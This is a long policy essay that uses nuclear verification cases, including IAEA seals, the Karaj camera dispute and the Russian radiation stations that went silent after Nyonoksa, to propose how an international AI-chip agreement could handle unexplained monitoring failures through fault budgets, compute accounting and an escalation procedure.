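Nuclear inspectors have dealt with unexplained failures for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use to bombs. Its inspectors visit each site only occasionally, so they leave seals and cameras behind and sometimes return to find one broken.

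### The life of a metal seal

Weichselbraun, who studied the IAEA's metal seals as an intern in its safeguards department, reports in *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* that the agency uses about 22,000 of them a year. Each seal is a small cap that snaps onto a disk and hides the knot in a wire, which might run through the handle of a vault door. Before a seal leaves Vienna, technicians drip solder inside the cap, scratch it by hand and photograph the scratches. When an inspector brings the seal back, technicians cut it open and compare the scratches with the photograph. The metal costs about $3 and the whole procedure up to $40.

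Technicians record any problem with a code. An untidy knot gets a code for a minor problem, and the seal may still pass. A slip knot, which is the inspector's mistake, makes the seal "unverified" because it can no longer be relied on to show tampering.

There seem to be no public figures for how many seals come back broken or unverified. One inspector told Weichselbraun that results are satisfactory "99.9 percent of the time", but the inspector was describing whole inspections, not a measured failure rate for seals. If one metal seal in 1,000 came back unverified, the IAEA would have 22 cases a year, few enough to investigate each one. If 100,000 chip enclosures each gave one false alarm per century, there would be about 1,000 false alarms a year.

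The technicians also believe that nobody has ever opened and closed a metal seal without leaving a trace. Weichselbraun quotes a seal expert's reply that such defeats are, by definition, never detected.

### Restoring knowledge without naming a culprit

Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to preserve continuity of knowledge. If an inspector measures and seals a container of plutonium, and the seal is intact a year later, nobody has to measure the plutonium again.

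In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) distinguishes discrepancies from anomalies. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in the operator's records, or between those records and what the state reported or the inspectors observed. It is resolved if it has an innocent cause or another satisfactory explanation. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or any other issue that restricts the IAEA's ability to reach a conclusion about the state. Examples include evidence of tampering with a seal and failure to meet an inspection objective "regardless of the reason".

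Because of that last phrase, the category applies whether or not the host is guilty. The IAEA can face the same anomaly after an accidental fire destroys a camera as after the host sets one on fire.

What happens after a seal breaks depends mostly on what was behind it:

1. If somebody has had to cut a seal, for example in an emergency, the IAEA expects to hear by the fastest means available.
2. The inspector looks up what the seal protected. If it was a box of inspection equipment, resetting the equipment may be enough. Below a certain amount of nuclear material, inspectors do not worry about a broken seal.
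3. For larger amounts, the inspector checks the camera footage and asks the operator what happened. A crew may have hit the seal with a machine.
4. If continuity of knowledge is lost, inspectors return urgently, measure or count the material again and put on new seals.
5. The IAEA sends the state a statement, usually within 60 days of the inspection, that lists any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved.

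The urgency of the return visit depends on the material. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months starting from low-enriched uranium. Where measuring the material again would be difficult, inspectors normally use two independent safeguards from the start, such as a seal and a camera.

The IAEA writes that an anomaly in seals or cameras does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and that measuring the material provides the "ultimate resolution". If all the plutonium is still there, inspectors can continue without knowing who broke the seal.

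Inspectors leave blame to the diplomats on the IAEA's Board of Governors, who do not always react most strongly to the break that most harms monitoring. In 2004 Iran removed seals from its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA reported that it could no longer monitor them effectively, but there was little outcry. In August 2005 Iran removed seals from a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan after announcing that it would. The IAEA could still monitor the plant, but the board found Iran in non-compliance the next month. Weichselbraun attributes the stronger reaction to an agreement that Iran had made with Britain, France and Germany between the two removals, which meant that removing the seals at Isfahan also broke a promise.

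### The missing recording at Karaj

Nobody disputed who removed the seals at Isfahan, but the cause was in dispute at Karaj, another Iranian site. The IAEA had four cameras there in a workshop that made centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. In February 2021 Iran stopped the voluntary monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. A temporary arrangement, due to expire on 24 June, kept the cameras running, but the recordings stayed in Iran, and the IAEA would receive them only if the deal was revived.

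After an incident at the workshop on 23 June, which Iran called sabotage and blamed on Israel, Iran took the cameras down. The IAEA asked to see them on 9 July and 12 August, according to its report of 7 September, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Inspectors saw them on 4 September, 73 days after the incident. One camera was destroyed, one was severely damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors sealed the storage media from three cameras without examining them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from its remains, and the IAEA asked Iran to find them and explain their absence.

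Iran let inspectors service equipment at its other sites later that month but turned them away from Karaj on 26 September, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), a follow-up report issued the same day. Euronews (2021) reported that Iran's envoy, Kazem Gharibabadi, argued that Karaj was still under "security and judicial investigations" and that the servicing agreement did not cover it. In October, Iran wrote that it was investigating whether the attackers had used the IAEA's cameras. IAEA head Rafael Grossi categorically rejected the idea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*.

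The two sides still disagreed in December. Grossi found it "very strange" that the storage unit had disappeared, while Iran's atomic energy organisation insisted that sabotage had destroyed the records (Masterson, 2022, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*).

Sabotage could explain the damage to the workshop without explaining what happened to the recording. The attack might have destroyed the storage unit, or it might have given Iran a chance to remove footage it did not want anyone to see. Iran alone had the remains for 73 days, so the inspectors could not tell whether the missing parts had survived the attack.

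Grossi also claimed that the cameras "cannot be tampered with". No one can prove this about an electronic device, though Iran does not appear to have published evidence that anyone hacked them.

The compromise did not establish the cause. On 15 December 2021, Iran and the IAEA agreed that the IAEA would give Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera to analyse in front of inspectors, and would install new cameras at Karaj (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2021). The IAEA did both before the end of the month. In January 2022 Iran moved the work to Esfahan (also spelled Isfahan), and the IAEA sealed the machines at Karaj and put cameras in the new workshop.

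New cameras could not show what had happened before they were installed. Masterson cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Iran had restarted the workshop in August 2021 and made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges. In June 2022 the IAEA concluded that it could not recover full continuity of knowledge of Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows since February 2021, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). At best, it could check whether Iran's future declarations were consistent with its other information. A year after the event, the IAEA still called it only "an incident" and seems never to have published a finding on the cause.

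Iran had agreed only to local storage of the cameras' footage, which made the dispute worse because whoever destroyed or removed the storage unit also destroyed the evidence. Encrypted copies sent abroad would have preserved the footage up to the moment of the attack.

### Silent stations after the Nyonoksa explosion

In the network run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), by contrast, each country operates the stations on its own territory. The network has more than 300 stations, and it monitors for nuclear explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles.

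On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a Russian rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five nuclear workers. Western analysts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days later the two nearest particle stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. According to a CTBTO simulation described by The Moscow Times (2019), any particles from the blast would probably have reached them shortly afterwards.

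The CTBTO contacted the stations immediately, and Russian officials replied that they had "communication and network issues", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in the University of Plymouth's *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (2019). More stations then went silent, and DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019) put the total at five. Russia had seven particle stations in operation.

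The stations are unlikely to have gone offline together by coincidence. If each were normally offline 5% of the time, and the outages were independent, at least four of the seven would be offline together for less than two hours a year. But Russia's defence ministry ran all of them, and they may have shared a network, so a single fault or a single order could have taken several offline.

The timing at Dubna and Kirov fits an order better than a fault, but other details point towards a fault. Bilibino, one of the silent stations, is in Russia's far east, thousands of kilometres from the explosion, so switching it off would have done little to hide the plume. On 20 August the head of the CTBTO, Lassina Zerbo, announced that Bilibino and another station, Peleduy, were working again and "backfilling" their data, as TASS reported. A station can backfill if it lost only its connection and kept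 recording, but not if somebody switched it off. Backfilling does not prove there was a fault, though, because an operator could also hold data back, study it and release it later. According to RFE/RL, the CTBTO did not comment that day on two other stations that had gone silent.

Zerbo accused nobody. He spoke of "technical problems", published the simulated path of the plume and praised the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation". Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* (2019). Ryabkov had a legal point, because the test ban treaty had not entered into force and the explosion was not a nuclear test, but that does not explain why the stations stopped sending data.

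No public finding seems to have settled the cause. The cause also mattered less than at Karaj, because the network had other stations and the Karaj workshop had no such backup. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, said the network was "too dense" for one country to hide an event by withholding data, according to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019).

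### Equipment that both sides can trust

Arms control experts planning how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads faced both the host's suspicion of the inspectors' equipment, as at Karaj, and outsiders' suspicion of equipment the host operated, as in 2019. An inspector wants proof that a closed container holds a real warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal the warhead's design.

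From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers, and Britain and Norway later developed one together. A detector with an information barrier takes a detailed measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only the result, such as a green or red light. The inspector has to worry that the host has rigged the light. But the host has to worry that the detector secretly stores the measurement, so it will not let the inspector take the detector home to check after it has been near a warhead.

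Random selection gets around this by letting the inspector take apart an identical copy. Suppose the host builds ten identical detectors. The inspector picks one at random for use and another to dismantle in a laboratory at home. The host does not know in advance which detectors will be chosen, so it cannot rig only the one that will be used.

With one detector dismantled, the host's best plan is to rig five of the ten. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged detector and dismantles an honest one is then

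5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%,

and the chance that the inspector dismantles a rigged one is 50%. If the inspector dismantles all nine of the others, the host does best by rigging a single detector, which escapes 10% of the time. A host that wants to avoid being caught would probably find either gamble unattractive.

This works only if the laboratory can recognise a rigged detector. A malicious circuit could consist of cells that look the same as harmless ones under a microscope. The flaw could also be in a commercial chip that both sides bought in good faith, in which case every unit has it and comparing twin units would not reveal it. Somebody could also alter the detector after it is chosen, so it needs seals and joint custody until the measurement is over.

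Testing cannot rule out hidden flaws either. If a hidden function responds only to one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The secret random settings that Vavrek and colleagues used can reveal that a detector has changed since its first test, but not that it was clean to begin with. According to the review that Cankaya quotes, there is still no proof that a device has no hidden flaw. Experts can make hidden flaws harder to plant and riskier to use, but the two sides still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

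Random selection should suit AI chips and network taps better than warhead detectors, because chips and taps are mass-produced. A verifier could pick 50 chips from a shipment of 10,000 and take them apart, at a small fraction of the shipment's cost. The sample camera that the IAEA gave Iran served a similar purpose, but the published terms had the IAEA supply it. A suspicious host would have had more reason to trust a camera it had picked at random from the IAEA's stock.

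### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty the government could accept and how much spying the inspections would allow. Neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

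An invented example shows why scientists could not settle whether three or seven inspections were enough. Suppose there are 100 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 14% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven have a 31% chance. The calculation doesn't show how high the chance needs to be. Real inspectors would also choose the most suspicious tremors, which would raise both chances by an amount the two sides could dispute.

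The talks also stalled over inspection procedures and treaty wording. The treaty the two countries signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Technical doubts could also serve political ends. A country can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a full test ban emphasised the assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Both sides could cite real science. Negotiators on AI chips could argue in the same way about tampering that rarely triggers a sensor, since nobody can measure how good a rival's best attack is.

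More research narrowed the argument. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the test ban's monitoring system. Daley thinks an equivalent for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles.

### What inspectors can measure again

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans, although weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI chips would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed. That conclusion is plausible for counting chips, but much less convincing when there is a gap in the record of what the chips did.

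Uranium and plutonium are rare, emit radiation and stay where someone puts them, so inspectors can measure them again if a seal breaks. But once a chip has finished a job and cleared its memory, inspecting it again can show that it is present and perhaps undamaged, but not what it calculated.

| What was lost | What inspectors can still check | What they may never recover |
|---|---|---|
| Seal on a plutonium container | The plutonium | Who broke the seal |
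| Camera footage of a centrifuge workshop | Declared parts and the machines that made them | How many undeclared parts left the building |
| Live data from a radiation station | Data the station stored, and readings from other stations | Air samples the station never took |
| Seal on a monitored AI chip | The chip, and work covered by earlier commitments | Work done while the meter was disabled |
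| All monitoring of an AI chip | The chip | What it computed |

Karaj is therefore a better guide to verifying chip use than a sealed container of plutonium is. Inspectors needed to know what the workshop had made, the parts were easy to hide, and the only direct record was gone. A trained model is even easier to hide than a centrifuge part, because it fits on a few disks and anyone who has it can copy it.

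Inspectors could still estimate the maximum computation the chips might have done while unmonitored. Suppose 1,000 H100 chips go unmonitored for 73 days, the length of time the IAEA waited to see its cameras. At 40% of peak speed, they could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the former US reporting rule. 50,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶, enough for a training run above the threshold. Even if the cause of the gap is equally unclear in both cases, it is tolerable for the 1,000 chips but could hide an entire violation for the 50,000.

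Some evidence of past computation may survive elsewhere, in power records or in hashes from network taps. But checking those hashes means rerunning the work, which could reveal far more to a rival than weighing a container of uranium reveals to the IAEA. Daley also warns that the strategic comparison with nuclear arms control is weak. Some nuclear treaties depended on both sides accepting that they were about equally vulnerable, but a country that expects a lasting lead in AI has less reason to accept limits.

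Measuring again also requires access, even for nuclear material. The IAEA (2026) reports that it stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025, and that by the end of that month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors. Five months after the attacks, it reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared nuclear material at the affected sites, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Measuring the uranium could still have answered many of its questions, but the inspectors could not reach it.

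## What an agreement can do with a signal nobody can attribute

Inspectors cannot remeasure a chip's past work as they can remeasure plutonium, so an agreement on AI chips needs rules for failures that stay unexplained. Published proposals contain few such rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into its rules, the institutions that settle disputes and punish violations, and the technical mechanisms, but analyses only the mechanisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, covers more of the problem. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and set deadlines for answering questions about "ambiguous situations".

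### Five rules for an unexplained failure

Suppose the usage meters on a rack of 72 chips stop reporting for two days, and nobody can find out why. An agreement could include any of five rules for this case.

| Rule | Effect on an honest host | Effect on a cheat | Verifier's temptation to pry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host answers for working monitors, whatever the cause | Pays for accidents and for other people's sabotage | Loses the malfunction excuse | Low, because the cause doesn't matter |
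| The host has a fault budget and must replace failed units | Knows in advance how many failures it may have | Can hide some cheating, but has to give up the altered units | Low until the host exceeds the budget |
| Refusing or delaying an inquiry counts as a breach | May have to choose between its secrets and its reputation | Cannot play for time | High, because the host cannot say no |
| Unverified chips count as working until the host disconnects them | Loses the use of some chips for a while | Cannot secretly run chips it has declared dead | Low, because the verifier only has to check the cables |
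| Only proven interference leads to a penalty | Is safe from punishment for accidents | Gains by destroying evidence | High, because the verifier needs proof |

Making the host responsible for its monitors is similar to how the IAEA classifies anomalies, regardless of their cause. But the consequences of a monitoring failure have to be mild. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes agreements in which a state would face retaliation if it failed to comply or to prove that it had. Other states would probably stop complying too. If every gap in a log had these consequences, one bad firmware update could end the agreement. It would be enough to require the host to restore the monitoring and accept limits on the affected chips until it does. The host also shouldn't be responsible for equipment that only the verifier can service.

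Fault budgets have a precedent in nuclear arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, so the two governments reached an oral understanding. *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* set out its terms in 1976. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, but either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States would also review each Soviet breach to check whether it was part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit.

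Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, had called the understanding "too loose" in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* and warned that it could make compliance hard to monitor. He wanted tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them. Scowcroft kept the allowance and instructed the US ambassador not to commit to any figure for the maximum size of a slight breach. Iklé had a point, because without a figure each side could decide for itself what was slight.

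Scowcroft's memo also let the United States keep designing tests for the full 150 kilotons, although it asked for measures to make excess yields less likely. This left no margin below the limit, so the country relied on the allowance to cover mistakes. A host with a fault budget could similarly save money on maintenance until it had used up its allowed faults.

A budget is harder to abuse if the host has to hand over each failed chip before installing a replacement, because it then cannot stockpile working chips that it has reported as failed. Under the MIRI draft's strict version of this rule, broken chips count as working until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without that body's permission.

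Treating a refusal as a breach would have led to the wrong conclusion in Iraq. *Verification for International AI Governance* recounts that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack him. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. A refusal shows that a host has something to hide, but not what it is. It would be safer to presume only that the chips in question did as much forbidden work as they could have done. The host should also have a less revealing alternative, such as giving up the chips for destruction.

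Disconnecting the chips gives the verifier the most assurance for the least intrusion. An inspector can check that a power cable is unplugged and sealed without learning anything about the host's work. But this doesn't show how the chips were used in the two days before the host disconnected the rack.

Punishing only proven interference would protect honest hosts best, but proof will be rare. The less likely it is, the larger the penalty needed to deter cheating. The verifier would also have a reason to demand more access each time it failed to prove interference.

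An agreement can combine the five rules if it separates precautions from punishment. A gap in monitoring, whoever caused it, would require the host to answer questions, replace the meters and disconnect the rack. The host would also have to prove that its chips were either monitored or switched off. Sanctions would require the accuser to prove that somebody had deliberately interfered.

Under the MIRI draft, the accuser does not have to prove a motive, because unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. The accuser still has to show that the training took place, and an unexplained gap is not enough to show that.

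### Judging by consequence

The precautions should match the seriousness of the gap in monitoring. Because nobody knows what caused the gap, the two sides can judge its seriousness by the most the chips could have done during it.

Take 5,000 chips that go unverified for 30 days. If each can perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 40% of an H100's peak speed, together they could do

5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

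How much this matters depends on the agreement's threshold.

| Threshold | The 30-day gap compared with it | Time 5,000 chips need to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶, the former US reporting rule | One twentieth | 19 months |
| 10²⁴, the MIRI draft's limit for training a new model | 5 times as large | 6 days |
| 10²³, its limit for further training of an older model | 50 times as large | 14 hours |
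| 10²², above which it requires monitoring | 500 times as large | 83 minutes |

The verifier should use the lowest limit that a cheat could have broken. A host with an existing model doesn't need to train a new one, so a 14-hour gap would already be long enough for a violation under the MIRI draft. A cautious verifier would also assume the chips ran at full speed, which raises the total to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

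Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a similar method compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the verifier check it, and then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is hard to show with most methods of telling permitted work from forbidden work.

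In any verification, it is much harder for a state to prove that it doesn't have something than to prove that it does. Compute accounting reduces this problem. A host can't prove that it never trained a secret model, but *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that chips are finite, so the more of their time the host accounts for, the smaller any secret project can be. This argument fails if the host also has chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

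Small gaps also add up, because a cheat could save a half-trained model and continue training it during the next gap. The two sides therefore need to keep a running total of unverified operations. Even an honest host's ordinary downtime would make this total large. If 0.5% of a fleet of one million chips is out of contact at any moment, and the verifier assumes that all of those chips are secretly working, the total would reach 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, nearly two-thirds of the 10²⁶ threshold.

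The host can reduce the yearly total by disconnecting chips quickly. Suppose outages last ten days on average, so that 500 chips lose contact every day. If the host disconnects each of them within a day, the total falls by 90%, to 6.3 × 10²⁴.

An agreement meant to last should probably add all the gaps together and assume, as *Verification for International AI Governance* deliberately does, that training distributed over many buildings will become almost as efficient as training in one place. The verifier could argue for a lower figure because, for now, chips scattered that way are hard to use for one training run.

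Judging a gap by its consequences works for limits on training but not for rules about how a host uses a model, since a fraud campaign might need only a few chips. Daley also points out that better algorithms change what a given amount of computation can achieve. Negotiators would have to lower the thresholds from time to time, and a gap that was once harmless could become serious.

### An escalation procedure

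A fixed series of steps would let most cases end before anyone had to reveal a secret. In the example below, the limits of 36 hours, five days and 24 hours come from the MIRI draft, and the other limits are illustrative.

| Step | Time limit | What happens | When the case can close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retest | 1 hour | The monitor repeats the check, and a spare monitor does the same | The check succeeds and no record is missing |
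| Data exchange | Host acknowledges within 36 hours and explains within 5 days | Host supplies repair records and the readings it committed to earlier; verifier supplies its own logs | The host's explanation predicts something that the verifier can confirm |
| Isolation of the rack | Depends on the number of chips | Host cuts the power and network links, and an inspector or independent sensor confirms this | Host restores the monitoring, and the gap is too short to matter |
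| Joint custody and laboratory examination | Seals within 2 days, results within 90 | Both sides seal the failed part and watch the examination; host installs a replacement | The laboratory finds a defect that accounts for the signal |
| Site visit | Access within 24 hours | Inspectors count chips and check seals, cables and cooling | They find an innocent cause that fits the records |
| Consultative commission | 30 days | Engineers and diplomats from both sides review the case in private | They agree on a cause or a remedy |
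| Proportionate remedy | 14 days | Host carries out measures that match the size of the gap | Both sides confirm that it has done so |

Most cases should not lead to a site visit. The verifier could reserve visits for large gaps, physical signs of interference, or sites that exceed their fault budget.

Isolation may have to happen much earlier than its place in the table suggests. One option is to require isolation before the unverified work could reach 10% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, 5,000 chips reach that point in 14 hours, before the host has to acknowledge the question, while a rack of 72 chips takes 40 days. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the 5,000 chips take 58 days. A single deadline would therefore be too late for a large cluster under a strict limit and needlessly early for one rack. The IAEA also sets its deadlines according to how quickly a state could turn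 the missing material into a bomb.

An honest host can prepare for isolation by keeping spare chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests something similar for sealed data centres, where the two sides would plan for some rate of malfunctions and ensure that the host's work could continue despite them. Once a rack is isolated, the laboratory can take its time, because the chips can do no further harm.

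The five-day limit for explanations is half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state to answer a request for clarification. The MIRI treaty sets a shorter limit because digital developments spread quickly, and it says that even five days may be too long. Daley likewise wants a rapid challenge process. He argues that detecting a forbidden training run gives the verifier information but no warning if the host has already finished and copied the model.

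The MIRI draft would let officials watch a site before a visit and search people and vehicles that leave it. This should stop the host from driving chips away during the 24 hours' notice, but not from wiping disks or reinstalling approved firmware. The inspectors would therefore rely heavily on records that the host had committed to before the alarm.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set up a consultative commission where American and Soviet officials could discuss compliance, unintended interference with each other's monitoring, and situations that either side considered ambiguous. The two governments could raise awkward questions there without publicly accusing each other.

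A host of AI chips could answer some of the verifier's questions in advance, for example by warning it before installing an urgent driver update that will make thousands of attestations fail. The alert system for AI incidents that the United States and China proposed in September 2026 might carry such warnings. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, describes it as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security, so the two governments would have to widen its purpose.

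The final remedy should depend on the running total of unverified operations. If the total is small, replacing the failed parts is enough. If it is larger, the host could accept more frequent checks or slower network links. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow connections to the outside. Such a group can still answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. If the total approaches the threshold, the host would have to switch chips off.

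### When the inquiry finds nothing

An inquiry can fail at several points. The records may be consistent with more than one explanation. A tamper response may have destroyed the evidence. The laboratory may be unable to reproduce the fault, as happened with about a third of the chips that Google returned. Inspectors may find every chip in its place. The commission may then split along national lines.

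The case should still close on time, with the cause recorded as unknown. The consequences would be the same as for an accident of that size:

- The host gives up the failed units and installs replacements that the verifier has picked at random from a shared stock.
- The failure counts against the host's fault budget.
- The operations that the chips could have done go into the running total.
- Both sides keep the evidence under joint seal and review all unexplained cases together once a year, looking for a pattern.

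In the 72-chip rack example, the two days without a meter add about 5 × 10²¹ operations, which is 0.5% of the strict threshold and 0.005% of the former US threshold. The host gets new meters without anyone having to decide whether it cheated.

The evidence is worth keeping because later tests may be better. In Cankaya's design, the verifier can recheck old records with newer software, so a cheater has to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. But the host would have to store the data for years, and the verifier might treat the option to reopen cases as an excuse to keep demanding data. An agreement could limit this by allowing each case to be reopened only once, and only for a test that both sides have already tried elsewhere.

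If the verifier cannot monitor some chips properly, the MIRI draft requires the host to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods continually confirm that they stay off. This requirement depends on the technical body's judgement that current methods do not provide enough assurance, not on a finding of guilt.

A gap that was already larger than the threshold is much harder to deal with, because the host may have trained and copied a model, and switching off chips afterwards does not delete it. The verifier can still make the model harder to use. If monitored chips may run only approved models, the host would need many hidden chips to run a secret one at scale. A sensible remedy would therefore be to check more of the host's inference for a year or two, though this would not stop the host from using the model on a small scale, for example to plan a few cyberattacks.

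### Alarms as a tool for spying and sabotage

The verifier may also want an inquiry for reasons unrelated to compliance. Repair records would reveal the size of a military data centre. Daley warns that even patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computers are, and that a rival could store such data and analyse it later with better AI.

Some equipment could also leak secrets through deliberate failures. The leak can be larger than the one bit per staged failure that Cankaya counts, because the verifier also learns which audits failed. With 1,000 audits a year and an agreed maximum of 10 failures, a malicious device could produce about 2.7 × 10²³ different patterns of failure, enough to leak 78 bits a year. With a maximum of 100 failures, it could leak more than 460 bits. A strong encryption key has 256 bits, so leaking one would take more than three years under the lower limit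 and less than a year under the higher one. Neither limit would allow a device to leak a useful part of a large model's weights.

A verifier could also provoke alarms to locate the data centres it monitors. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers sealed data centres in shipping containers, which a military could move while their sensors kept reporting. The verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and note when each container's sensors reacted. Repeating this from a few different places would reveal where the containers were. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder, but they would also leave investigators with less evidence after a real alarm.

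An agreement can reduce the verifier's incentives by giving it its own fault budget. Failures in equipment that the verifier built or services would count against that budget. If the verifier exceeded it, the host could take some of the devices apart and choose replacements at random. The agreement should also list in advance what the verifier may ask for at each step, so that an alarm doesn't justify inspecting everything.

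Third parties are harder to deter because they have not signed the agreement, but they gain less from sabotage if unexplained alarms lead only to replacements and temporary isolation. If every unexplained alarm counted as cheating, a third country could end the agreement by jamming a few sensors. Under the milder rule, it would have to disable monitors on thousands of chips, which takes more effort and leaves more evidence.

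### Who keeps the records, sets the budget and pays

Proposals differ on who should see the records. In Daley's example, a secretariat run jointly by the two governments receives narrowly defined reports, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for access when something looks wrong. He wants the monitoring to be "filterable", meaning the host can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The MIRI draft also has a joint technical body, but requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered.

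Daley's approach seems better suited to records of failures. The host could keep the raw data, and the verifier could keep the hashes. The secretariat would keep the case files and tell the two governments only a host's running total and whether it was within budget. At least one encrypted copy of the monitors' recordings should be stored outside the host's control, so that an explosion or a fire cannot destroy the only evidence, as may have happened at Karaj.

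A secretariat of this kind would be unusual between two states. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties for *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 article from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In treaties between two states, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution in 47% of cases. If the United States and China followed the usual pattern, each would keep its own files, and they would have to compare them whenever they disputed a case.

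Neither side should set the fault budget alone, because the host would want it high and the verifier would want it low. A joint technical body could set it by testing chips that neither side had been able to manipulate, and repeat the tests for each new chip generation. Daley proposes a similar approach to testing monitoring methods, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty.

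The fault budget would sometimes have to change quickly. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change certain technical limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approves it. A similar rule could raise the budget for a month when a bad software update causes failures in many countries.

The failed chips themselves would cost relatively little. The MIRI draft puts the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at around $500,000, or about $31,000 each. At that price, destroying 380 chips a year in laboratory examinations, as in the earlier example, would cost about $12 million, or 0.04% of the value of a fleet of one million such chips. Engineers' time and idle racks would probably cost more.

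If the verifier paid for every examination that found nothing, it would be tempted to examine too few chips. If the host paid, the verifier could order examinations just to impose costs on the host. A reasonable split would have the host pay for ordinary repairs, as any owner does, and a joint fund pay for laboratory work and the chips it destroys. If the laboratory proved interference, the guilty party would repay the fund.

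### Attribution, political settlement or automatic triggers

Three recent proposals handle ambiguity differently. Cankaya wants every investigation to end by attributing the anomaly to either technical error or malice. This would be the best outcome for deterrence, because a cheat could not count on passing off tampering as a malfunction. But such a procedure needs a default for cases without evidence. If the default is error, a cheat can escape blame by destroying the evidence, and if it is malice, honest hosts and victims of sabotage will sometimes be blamed. A procedure can guarantee a decision about what the host must do next, but it cannot guarantee that the cause is identified correctly.

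Daley doubts that better evidence would settle the matter. Tests can show how often a sensor raises false alarms and how small a violation it can detect, but governments have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. He therefore regards adequate verification as a political settlement. He also describes a feedback loop that could make a settlement harder to keep. Fear of spying leads a host to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying.

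An unexplained alarm could start this loop at any time. Daley's suggestions are meant only to slow it. He would base new demands for access on tested evidence, and have the two sides agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of mutual market access. A limit on the running total of unverified operations would be one such agreement. The limit would be a political choice, but once the governments had signed it, they could no longer argue about it case by case.

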